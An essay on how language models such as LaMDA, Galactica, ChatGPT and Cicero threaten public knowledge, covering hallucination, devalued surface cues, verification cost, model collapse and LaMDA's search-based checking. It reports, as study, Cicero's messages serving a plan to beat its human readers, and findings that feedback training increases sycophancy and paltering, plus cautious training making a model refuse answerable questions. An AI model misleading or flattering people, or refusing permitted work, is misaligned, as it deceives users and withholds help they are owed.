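# Risks of Language Models Such as LaMDA, ChatGPT, Galactica and Cicero for Public Knowledge

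## Four language models of 2022 and the warnings they prompted

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. After training on an enormous amount of human writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. In 2022, three companies let outsiders interact with four such systems: Google's LaMDA, Meta's Galactica and Cicero, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. All four wrote fluently, but some of what they wrote was false. By December, several researchers were warning in print that language models would damage shared knowledge, meaning what the public can rely on because trusted people and institutions have checked it.

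### How a language model produces a sentence

Training is a guessing exercise. The program receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. An automatic procedure then looks up the word that the human author actually wrote and nudges the program's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this word would have scored a little higher. In symbols, for a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training pushes up the sum

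$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the program gives to each word in view of the words before it. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, according to Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*.

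Nothing in a language model's calculation of the next word represents truth. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, discusses the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is". The correct continuation is "Burundi", but "Uganda", which lies to the north, would make a sentence that is just as grammatical and sounds just as confident. A well-trained model will very probably write "Burundi", because people who write about Rwanda mostly get its neighbours right. Truth therefore influences the output only through the habits of the people who wrote the training text. Where they wrote little, disagreed or were wrong, the model still produces an equally confident-sounding sentence.

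Researchers call the result a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, suggest that one cause is that a model storing information in its parameters may blend separate pieces of it. Shanahan argues more generally that predicting the word "Burundi" is different from knowing where Burundi is, though he allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

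After this first stage, companies usually add fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or ratings to change how the model behaves. Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, about 121,000 turns in all, and had other crowdworkers mark whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. These ratings measure the quality of conversation and barely reflect accuracy. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a toy program that answers "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement, and scores 70% on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models.

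ChatGPT's conversational manner comes from training on human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that uses people's ratings to steer a model toward the answers they prefer. OpenAI (2022) described the steps at the launch. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second program, a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Over several rounds, it adjusted ChatGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

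On Shanahan's account, the model still predicts likely words after this training, but now they are likely words that users and raters would approve of. People often approve of answers that are true, and he thinks the method can improve factual accuracy. But raters can also approve of a wrong answer when they can't tell it from a right one. OpenAI conceded that this stage of training had "no source of truth", and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Length, fluency and a list of references are surface cues, features of text that readers take as signs of reliability. The obvious remedy, training the model to be more cautious, made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

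Another approach is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents while answering so that it can base its answer on them. LaMDA already worked this way in 2022. Crowdworkers researched factual claims with a search tool, and the model learned from their example to send its own queries. Google's team measured the effect by groundedness, the share of responses making claims about the world whose claims are supported by a known source. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as Thoppilan and colleagues noted, but the reader can judge the source and check whether the model has reproduced it faithfully.

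### The four systems

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was Google's attempt at open-ended conversation, which might start with a television show and end with a debate about regional cooking. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first showed it at the company's developer conference in May 2021, where it played the part of Pluto, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021) reported. In its first post about the system, *LaMDA*, Google wrote that language models often struggle to stick to facts. The technical paper followed in January 2022. Public access began on 25 August 2022. People had to request access to the AI Test Kitchen app, and Google admitted small groups of users in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google opened registration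 in New Zealand that October (Google, 2022).

Meta unveiled Galactica, a model of scientific text, on 15 November 2022. Its makers wanted to relieve scientists of information overload. They argued that search engines only point to the literature, whereas a language model could combine what the papers contain and write a review or encyclopedia article. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers, a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection than was usual. Special markers around references in the training text let a researcher ask Galactica to predict a citation for any passage. The model relied on its parameters alone, without retrieving documents, though Taylor and colleagues noted "the strong case for using retrieval augmentation" in later work. The demonstration model also lacked the kind of human-feedback training that ChatGPT received, and the project's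 lead author called it "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Anyone could use the demonstration on the web. Meta took it down after three days of criticism, though the code stayed available (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*).

Cicero, also from Meta, can only play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. The players negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. Meta (2022) announced the system on 22 November. It had already entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October, where Cicero sent 5,277 messages and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Meta published the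 code and let researchers apply for the data.

Cicero also has a planning program, which the other three lack. It predicts what every player will do and chooses both Cicero's own moves and the moves to seek from the player being addressed. The language model turns these planned moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, into a message. A plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help might become a polite request for support there. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position. When experts judged messages written for 126 game situations, they found 76% of those from a plain language model consistent with the plan, compared with 93% when the model received both the state of the board and the intent.

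Cicero therefore raises a different question. The worry with LaMDA, Galactica and ChatGPT is that prediction alone does not steer the text towards truth. Cicero's text follows a plan for winning a game against the people who read it. It is worth asking whether such a system deceives or manipulates its readers, which counting factual errors cannot show.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant fine-tuned from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, on 30 November 2022 (VentureBeat, 2023). The company called the release a research preview, made it free and asked users to report problems. It also warned them that the system "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". More than a million people tried it within a few days. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, ChatGPT was not particularly more intelligent or powerful than earlier versions of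 GPT-3. If that is right, it was new mostly in how many people could use such a system and how easily they could do so.

### What the critics predicted

The best-known warnings appeared within two weeks of that release. In *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, dated 12 December, Marcus (2022), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, argued that the systems threaten "the fabric of society" because they are unreliable, easy to automate and almost free to run. He adapted the argument for a wider readership in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. On 13 December, the linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Chirag Shah, both of the University of Washington, published *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* with IAI, the Institute of Art and Ideas. They named Galactica, ChatGPT and LaMDA, and called such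 models "not fit for purpose as information access systems", partly for a philosophical reason that would hold even if the answers were accurate.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A student who pastes a hallucinated answer into a web forum in good faith spreads misinformation. The same text would be disinformation if an agency ordered ten thousand such posts to confuse voters. The information ecosystem is the people, institutions and technologies that produce, check, spread and use information, including the forum, its moderators, its readers and the search engine that indexes it.

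Taken together, the warnings come down to five claims that evidence can test:

1. Language models often state falsehoods.
2. People believe those falsehoods.
3. False text fills the sources that others rely on.
4. Propagandists gain greatly.
5. Trust in true information falls.

Few disputed that the models stated falsehoods, since Google and OpenAI had both said so. It was less clear whether they did so often. Marcus gave striking examples, including an answer recommending crushed porcelain in breast milk for its nutritional value, but examples that people went looking for can't establish how frequent such errors were. He also wrote that such systems contain "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth of what they say". That was too sweeping even in 2022, because LaMDA could consult a search tool.

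The claim that people will believe what these models write rests on the models' fluency. Bender and Shah urged readers to resist the instinct to trust a human-sounding machine. In a passage that Mind Matters' *Why We Should Not Trust Chatbots As Sources of Information* (2022) reproduces, they warned that apparent fluency does not entail accuracy or trustworthiness. Snoswell and Burgess had tried Galactica on topics from their own fields and found that it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that an explanation is useless to readers who must already be experts to catch its mistakes. This is a good reason to expect that people will be fooled, but experiments on readers are needed to observe whether they are.

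Marcus's example of polluted sources was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. He feared for its database of more than 30 million questions and answers, and he called the site a canary in a coal mine. Snoswell and Burgess had a similar fear about fake papers reaching peer reviewers who were already short of time. On Stack Overflow, false text arrived in bulk almost at once, but the site noticed it and acted, which suggests that the damage depends on how well each source can defend itself.

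Marcus argued that language models could make propaganda cheaper. He wrote that Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model could cost less than $500,000. An independent researcher, Shawn Oakley, had shown him how easily ChatGPT produced disinformation about vaccines, including an invented study attributed to a real medical journal. Marcus added that occasional nonsense from the model is no drawback for a propagandist who wants only volume and confusion. His price comparison is weak because it sets an organisation's monthly spending against the one-off price of a tool. Propaganda operations also have to do more than write. If finding an audience is the harder part, cheaper text helps much less than Marcus's comparison implies.

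Marcus expected the flood to leave people "unable to know what we can trust", and Snoswell and Burgess thought that Galactica risked further eroding public trust in science. This prediction is slightly at odds with the one about belief, because people who accept whatever a fluent machine tells them trust too much, while people who give up on reliable sources trust too little. Both could happen, to different people or at different times, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

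The critics wrote about the systems of 2022. By December 2026, language models are far more capable and more than a billion people use them. An OpenAI executive put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The models still make errors, and at that scale even rare errors add up. If each of those users asked one factual question a week and 1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 12 million false answers every week.

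## The argument that imitation of true text harms shared knowledge

People have always dealt with gossip, advertising and careless reporting, and they mostly cope because they know roughly which sources to trust. A count of false answers, even 12 million a week, therefore does not by itself show harm to shared knowledge. The critics' deeper worry is that language models undermine people's ability to judge sources. A model trained on reliable writing learns to reproduce its style, and uses the same polished style when the content is wrong.

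Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a language model for likely text, whether or not that text is true.
2. Readers judge text by surface cues, and imitation makes those cues worthless.
3. Plausible text becomes cheaper to make than to check.
4. The damage accumulates, because people and later models learn from machine-written text.

If all four premises hold, false claims circulate, readers can't tell them from true ones, nobody can check them fast enough, and new writing builds on them. Each premise has some support but also faces a serious objection.

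### Likely text and true text

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, explain the phrase as the idea that models merely repeat and rephrase what people have already written on the web. Bender and Alexander Koller gave some of the reasoning in a 2020 thought experiment. As Reynolds (2026) retells it in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and tries to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller conclude that, because the octopus has never observed either island, its replies have no connection to what the two people are discussing.

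Other philosophers have made the charge a moral one, borrowing the word "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In the passage reproduced by Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound as if he had is a good example, even though some of what he says may well be true.

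Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT in 2024. They call speech "soft bullshit" if it shows no concern for truth, and "hard bullshit" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about his aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit but more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require the program to have something like intentions. On their view, ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit too, because the process that produces them is just as indifferent to truth. The label therefore describes how the text is produced and doesn't measure how often it is right.

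Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter needs an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would accuse him of bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in the sense that matters. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. In the longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications and that its rhetoric hinders teaching students to use these tools well.

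The compass example illustrates reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains as the view that whether a belief counts as justified or as knowledge depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. Someone who reads 20 degrees off a good thermometer knows the temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't understand heat. So if a model gives the right capital city 99 times out of 100, a person who learns capitals from it may know them, even if the model, like the octopus, lacks understanding. I think this is the best reply to the claim that a mere imitator can't be a source of knowledge.

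A weakness of the reply is that it depends on what counts as the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a method's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability in situations like the one at hand. A model can be nearly perfect on capital cities and poor on page references, partly because rarely mentioned facts leave little pattern to learn, yet its tone is the same for both. Similarly, a thermometer that works in living rooms but fails without warning in ovens is a bad guide to ovens, however good its average. Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs taken from conversational AI are based on neither testimony nor instrument readings, the two usual categories. Philosophers developed the idea of an instrument reading for signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces sentences.

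Reynolds divides the cases more usefully by assessing the model together with whatever records, tools or human reviewers can correct it on a given task. If the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" comes from a calibrated instrument, logs and standards would expose a mistake. If a model writes the same sentence because such numbers are usual in laboratory reports, nothing in the process would have exposed a mistake. A model that runs its own code and reads the error messages does have such a check. Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair a new error "corrective control", and he predicts that each addition to a model will help only where it supplies the missing check. He expects retrieval to help when the model lacks access to records, and human-preference feedback to improve conversation before it improves accuracy.

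*The Polite Liar* (2025) overstates the problem with feedback training when it claims that such training creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", so that making an answer truer doesn't increase the model's reward. Raters who spot an error can mark the answer down. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is more careful and quantitative. Its Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with how likely the model internally rates the assertion to be true, and the paper reports that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference to truth. It also reports that paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, became notably more frequent and more harmful.

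This finding supports the critics, but it conflicts with the strongest form of the premise. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones. But an index of indifference compares a model's assertions with its internal estimate of truth, so it requires the model to have one. The defensible premise is more modest: a model's reliability varies with the topic and with the checks attached to the model, and its prose gives little sign of this variation.

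### How imitation devalues surface cues

Readers who can't check a claim judge it by its form. Writing a careful argument with a list of references used to take effort, and people who made that effort had usually read about the subject. Form was therefore decent evidence, though never proof, that a claim was reliable.

Some invented numbers show how much imitation could change this. Suppose that 70 of every 100 claims in circulation are true, and that scholarly form appears in 90% of the true claims but only 10% of the false ones. That gives 63 true claims and 3 false ones in scholarly dress, so a reader who sees the form can be about 95% confident:

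$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{form}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95.$$

Now suppose that language models make scholarly form nearly free, and it appears in 80% of false claims.

| Out of 100 claims, 70 of them true | Form in 10% of false claims | Form in 80% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims in scholarly form | 63 | 63 |
| False claims in scholarly form | 3 | 24 |
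| Chance that a scholarly-looking claim is true | 95% | 72% |
| Chance that a plain-looking claim is true | 21% | 54% |

A reader who ignored form would be 70% confident, so the cue now adds two percentage points. At 90% it would add nothing. The number of true claims is the same throughout, but the reader becomes less able to pick them out.

Readers who don't notice the change remain 95% confident and accept eight times as many falsehoods as before. Readers who notice it have to become less confident in well-documented truths too, because they can no longer distinguish them from the imitations. The same imitations can therefore cause both the misplaced trust and the loss of trust that critics predicted in 2022.

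Heersmink and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if somebody were typing, and used the pronoun "I". They argue that such features encourage people to treat the program as a "quasi-other", something more than an object and less than a person, and that people tend to trust it more as a result. Users can't tell from a smooth conversation when to be careful. In March 2023 one of the team asked Google Search and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's highlighted answer was 1503, which was right, but ChatGPT answered 1802.

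A chatbot's answer can also remove evidence that readers would otherwise have seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that a search engine returns a range of documents for the user to judge, while a language model combines its material into one text. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausibility replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, is more concerned with authorship. Readers used to be able to infer that a text came from a person who meant it and could answer for it. Machine text that they can't distinguish from human text weakens that inference, even when every sentence is correct.

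Arguments can lose their value as evidence, just as references can. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers systems that are far more persuasive than people but not reliably truthful. If such systems made convincing arguments for false conclusions common, the fact that an argument is convincing would be much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, in which a person loses the grounds for a belief without gaining evidence that it is false. Good arguments by honest people would lose value as evidence too. This problem depends on machines becoming that persuasive while remaining unreliable.

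The calculation above increases the number of false claims in scholarly form but omits the true claims that a model writes in the same style. If a model that always uses scholarly form adds 100 claims to the original 66 scholarly-looking ones, 63 of which are true, the effect depends on the model's accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, 158 of the 166 claims are true, so the share of true claims stays at 95%. If it is right 70% of the time, the share falls to 80%. Fluent writing therefore makes scholarly form a less reliable cue only when the writing is inaccurate, either because the model is inaccurate or because people use an accurate one to write things they know to be false.

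Readers can also use cues that are harder to fake, such as who published a claim or whether a cited reference supports it. But reading a list of references can take an afternoon, while glancing at it takes a second, so the argument now depends on how much effort checking takes.

### Cheap writing and expensive checking

A model can produce a paragraph with five references in seconds. Somebody then has to check whether the five works exist, contain what the paragraph attributes to them and are any good. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" as a threat and discusses how AI changes how hard it is to take part in public life. Suppose a website's volunteers can check 100 posts a day. They can check half of the posts if 200 arrive each day, but only 5% if 2,000 do, even if the new posts are no worse than the old ones.

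The Effective Altruism Forum post *Coordination without truth* connects this shortage with the problem of surface cues. It argues that when verification is scarce, sensible people stop checking for themselves and rely on consensus, authority and fluency. With language models, fluent text takes almost no effort to produce. Consensus is also unreliable if many of the agreeing voices come from the same model.

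Running a program against a set of tests can take less work than writing the program, so checking is not always harder than writing. A model with a search tool can also look up references, so language models can help to check the text they produce. Checking still takes a lot of work where it requires a new observation, such as a laboratory test or a visit to the place in question.

The best-known objection, which the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier put forward, is that supply was never the bottleneck. There was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read. What limits its effect is people's attention and their appetite for it. For any one reader,

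$$\text{falsehoods read} = \text{items read} \times \text{share of those items that are false}.$$

Ten million new articles leave the amount people read almost unchanged, because people have no more time to read than before. The articles can change what people read only if they reach them, which depends on search rankings, whom people follow and what they like. People who want to read that vaccines are poisonous can already find as many articles saying so as they want. On this view, new propaganda mostly competes with old propaganda for the same audience.

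This argument is a convincing reply in theory to the fear that easily produced text alone will transform propaganda, and records of actual campaigns can test it. It applies less well to people whose job is to deal with whatever arrives. A journal editor, a forum moderator or a court clerk can't scroll past a bad submission. Easily produced text takes up their time even when they reject all of it, leaving less time to check everything else.

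The demand-side objection also depends on the assumption that text must find readers after it is written. A chatbot's answer already has a reader, the person who asked the question. Someone who asks about the side effects of a medicine does not want misinformation, but will still read a false answer. The objection therefore gives good reason to worry less about large numbers of unread articles, but does little to reduce the concern about errors in answers that people have requested.

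### When machine text becomes the source

A false answer can do more harm if it enters the record than if it disappears when the conversation ends. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "Bixonimania", an apparently fabricated disease that first appeared in preprints attributed to a researcher who did not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Each repetition looked like another source, but all of them led back to the same invention. This is only one case, and one that came to light, so it can't establish how common such chains are.

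Model collapse, a more systematic form of the problem, is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal treatment and lists three sources of error: the training sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may not find the best fit.

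A bell curve is enough to show the effect of the finite sample. Suppose the curve describes the spread of some quantity in the real world. Draw 100 values from it, fit a new bell curve to them, then throw the values away. Draw 100 values from the new curve, fit another, and carry on. The 100 values always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance, the usual measure of spread, comes out too small by an average of 1 part in 100. (This holds for the standard maximum-likelihood fit, which divides by 100 when it averages the squared distances.) After $t$ generations the expected variance is

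$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2,$$

and since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, about 37% remains after 100 generations.

The tails shrink the most. On the original curve, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre. On a curve with 37% of the variance, only about 0.1% lie that far out. If the curve represented opinions or rare medical cases, the unusual ones would have almost vanished. The centre also shifts, because every new sample has a slightly different average. After 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started.

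The 37% is also an average over many repetitions, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. The usual statistical correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, stops the average from shrinking, but a typical run still ends with about 36% of the variance because the correction doesn't restore lost information.

Everything here depends on throwing the old values away. Suppose instead that every generation keeps all earlier values, including the 100 real ones, and adds 100 new ones. The $k$-th fit then rests on $100k$ values, and its expected loss is only $1/(100k^2)$: 1% at the first fit, 0.25% at the second, 0.11% at the third. The losses shrink so fast that their total has a limit:

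$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100k^2}\right) \approx 0.984.$$

However long the process runs, the expected variance stays above 98% of the original.

Research on actual generative models supports the same conclusion. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes other work in which a regular supply of new real data also prevented it. However, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on the growing mixture can end up worse than one trained on real data alone, because the mixture comes to contain too much synthetic data. Developers who keep their archives therefore have little reason to fear a runaway collapse, but they can't substitute machine text for human text without risking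 a worse model.

An archive also contains nothing about what happened after it closed, so somebody has to make the effort to find out new facts. Researchers on social learning call this difficulty Rogers' paradox. In a changing world, some people learn by investigating, and others copy them with less effort. Copying works better than investigating while there are few copiers. As their number grows, more of them copy outdated information from one another, until copying is no better than investigating. The population then does no better on average than it did before anyone copied.

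*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues that add an AI system that everyone can learn from and that itself follows the population's average. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed them. This result is encouraging if people notice the failure, as they would with a wrong recipe, but they may never discover that they copied the wrong date for a battle.

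Model-written text can also feed back into models without any retraining. A model that uses retrieval may find web pages that an earlier version of itself wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and finds that the model's answers collapse when the retrieved documents are its own. Software that detects machine-written text would not solve the problem. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them herself. Although she wrote the prose, the list came from the model, and the next model to look up the question will find it confirmed in her article. The same paper concedes that writers who all used Google's top results had a similar effect, though such articles cost more to produce then.

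A language model asked what causes inflation may answer "monetary policy", which is a respectable answer but ignores other schools of economic thought. Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers uses this example to explain "knowledge collapse", the gradual narrowing of the information available to people, which can happen even if every individual statement is true. The Decoder's *To avoid AI-driven "knowledge collapse", humans must actively preserve specialized expertise* describes his model, in which members of a community choose between learning by traditional methods and learning more cheaply through AI, whose answers cluster around common views. When AI made learning 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than they otherwise would have been. Later generations took the narrowed range as the limit of what was worth knowing. The effect was weaker when people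 placed enough value on seeking out diverse sources.

The figure of 2.3 comes from Peterson's simulation and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The real effect depends heavily on how far people cut back their own inquiries when AI becomes cheaper. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism of a different model of knowledge collapse, which concerns AI agents. That model's central result depends on how strongly human effort responds to AI, which nobody had measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption the paper calls increasingly difficult to sustain.

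Narrowing can affect the meaning of words as well as the range of facts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. The phrase can reasonably mean several things, and ChatGPT's screening applied one of them without a hearing or an appeal. Judges and officials also have to choose between meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that institutions usually do so through recognisable procedures, in which others can challenge the reasons and the people who gave them. If later systems reuse the model's reading, it can become the default. Peterson's inflation case and the library case both suggest that counting only false statements would miss part of the damage.

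### Reliable answers without understanding

If models became almost perfectly accurate, most of the argument so far would lose its force, but one worry would get stronger. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes between reliably passing on information and understanding why it is true. Hila accepts that language models can do the first, but denies that they have reflective justification, a grasp of the reasons that support a claim. Hila thinks that only reflective justification produces knowledge. Reliabilists would disagree, because they think a dependable source can be enough.

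The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", but there is a practical difference too. It is useful to know that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but someone who also knows why can tell when corrosion has made the figure obsolete. Hila fears that as models become more reliable, people will have less incentive to learn why things are true. They would get correct results but become worse at their professional and civic duties, and if many people did this, society would produce less understanding overall.

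Hila's account allows for the obvious objection that nearly everyone already relies on others for nearly everything they know. Few patients, for example, could explain how their medicines work. He asks people who don't know the reasons for a claim to keep assessing how reliable their sources are, and says their duty to understand applies mainly in their own field. So a patient may trust a pharmacist, but the pharmacist should know why two drugs interact. The danger would come if the pharmacist, the person who wrote the guidelines and the reviewer who approved them had all taken the answer from a model. Hila recommends norms for individual users and organisations, and in some cases legal constraints.

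He may underestimate how much the models themselves can contribute. His claim that they only transmit information whose basis people have already established is close to the assumption that *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes as hard to sustain. A user can also ask a model for reasons and learn from the explanation, though there is little evidence on whether people bother to ask. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, with a statistical link through cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool). This is only an association, and people who are less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

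Offloading could go beyond calculation and memory. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) extends the idea to forming beliefs, and warns that an update to a widely used model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the concern that agents could weaken curiosity. If an agent solves problems before its user has put them into words, the user may get less practice at noticing gaps in what they know.

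Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, group these concerns under three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. Persuasion includes deliberate misuse and unintended effects such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Feedback loops between people and AI systems, or between AI systems, narrow the range of ideas they draw on. Yang and colleagues think this is already making ideas more uniform and may eventually split the public into groups with little in common.

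Their scheme is broader than the four-premise argument, because persuasion can use true statements and offloading can happen even when the answers are correct. They also think AI could improve people's reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. They worry most that the mechanisms amplify one another. A reader who has lost the habit of checking is easier to persuade, and what that reader publishes may become training text for the next model.

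## What LaMDA and Galactica got wrong

Google and Meta both knew that fluent text could be false, and each tried a different remedy, but neither was enough. Google gave LaMDA a search tool and trained it to check its own drafts. Meta selected Galactica's training text carefully, hoping that a model trained on science would write reliable science. The evidence consists of cases from 2022, drawn from two technical papers by the developers and outsiders' trials of early versions of the systems. It is most useful for showing how false statements arise.

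### How LaMDA checked a draft

Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. One of the paper's authors asked LaMDA what it thought of her work. The basic model first wrote a draft, which users don't normally see. It praised the sculptures and added that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That sounds like something an art lover might know. But the paper dates Miró's active years from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions to the early 1970s. (Miró in fact kept working until shortly before his death in 1983, so the dates make the influence unlikely without ruling it out.)

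LaMDA then switched to a research phase. It took the conversation and the draft as input and wrote a new line. The first word of that line determined whether it went to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator) or to the user as the finished reply. LaMDA sent the tools the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returned a snippet from an Australian gallery's website about Gascoigne coming to art late in life. LaMDA repeated the query and got the next snippet from the same page, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before taking up sculpture. The loop could run up to four times, but LaMDA stopped after two. Its reply told the user about the flower arrangement, linked to the gallery's page and left out Miró.

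LaMDA dropped the claim about Miró because nothing in the search results supported it, although neither snippet contradicted it. This approach is cautious, but it also removes true claims whenever the search misses the evidence.

LaMDA learned to research its statements by imitating crowdworkers, who also rewrote the statements to fit what they found. Google collected about 40,000 conversational turns of this kind. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search system returns 35, and the model learns to rewrite the sentence with 35. Google wrote no separate rule for when to search, so the model had to predict when to do so and could be wrong.

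### What the checking achieved

Google tested LaMDA on 784 turns of conversation about various topics, and three crowdworkers judged each response. Of the responses that made claims about the world, 73.2% had support in a known source. Google also reported a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which means that LaMDA supplied a web address in 65% of the responses that needed one. The name is misleading because a response could count towards that figure even if the page didn't support the claim.

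More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual responses lacked support, even though it could use a search engine. Crowdworkers with the same tools did much better. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers' results may themselves be a low standard, since the workers had little training and no special incentive to write well.

A bigger model would not have solved the problem. Google compared versions with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The larger ones held better conversations and made better-supported claims, perhaps because they could memorise more uncommon facts. But memorised facts are not enough for questions whose answers change, such as the time in California or Nadal's age. Size alone also did little for safety, which Google measured against a list of rules covering harm, unfair bias and misinformation. The training text contained both safe and unsafe material,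 and a model trained only to predict text reproduces both. Fine-tuning on rated examples improved safety at every size.

Even the supported answers could be false. The raters compared a claim with search results, so they would pass an error that many websites repeated. In the training data, Google also exempted claims from checking if three crowdworkers all believed them, which lets common misconceptions through.

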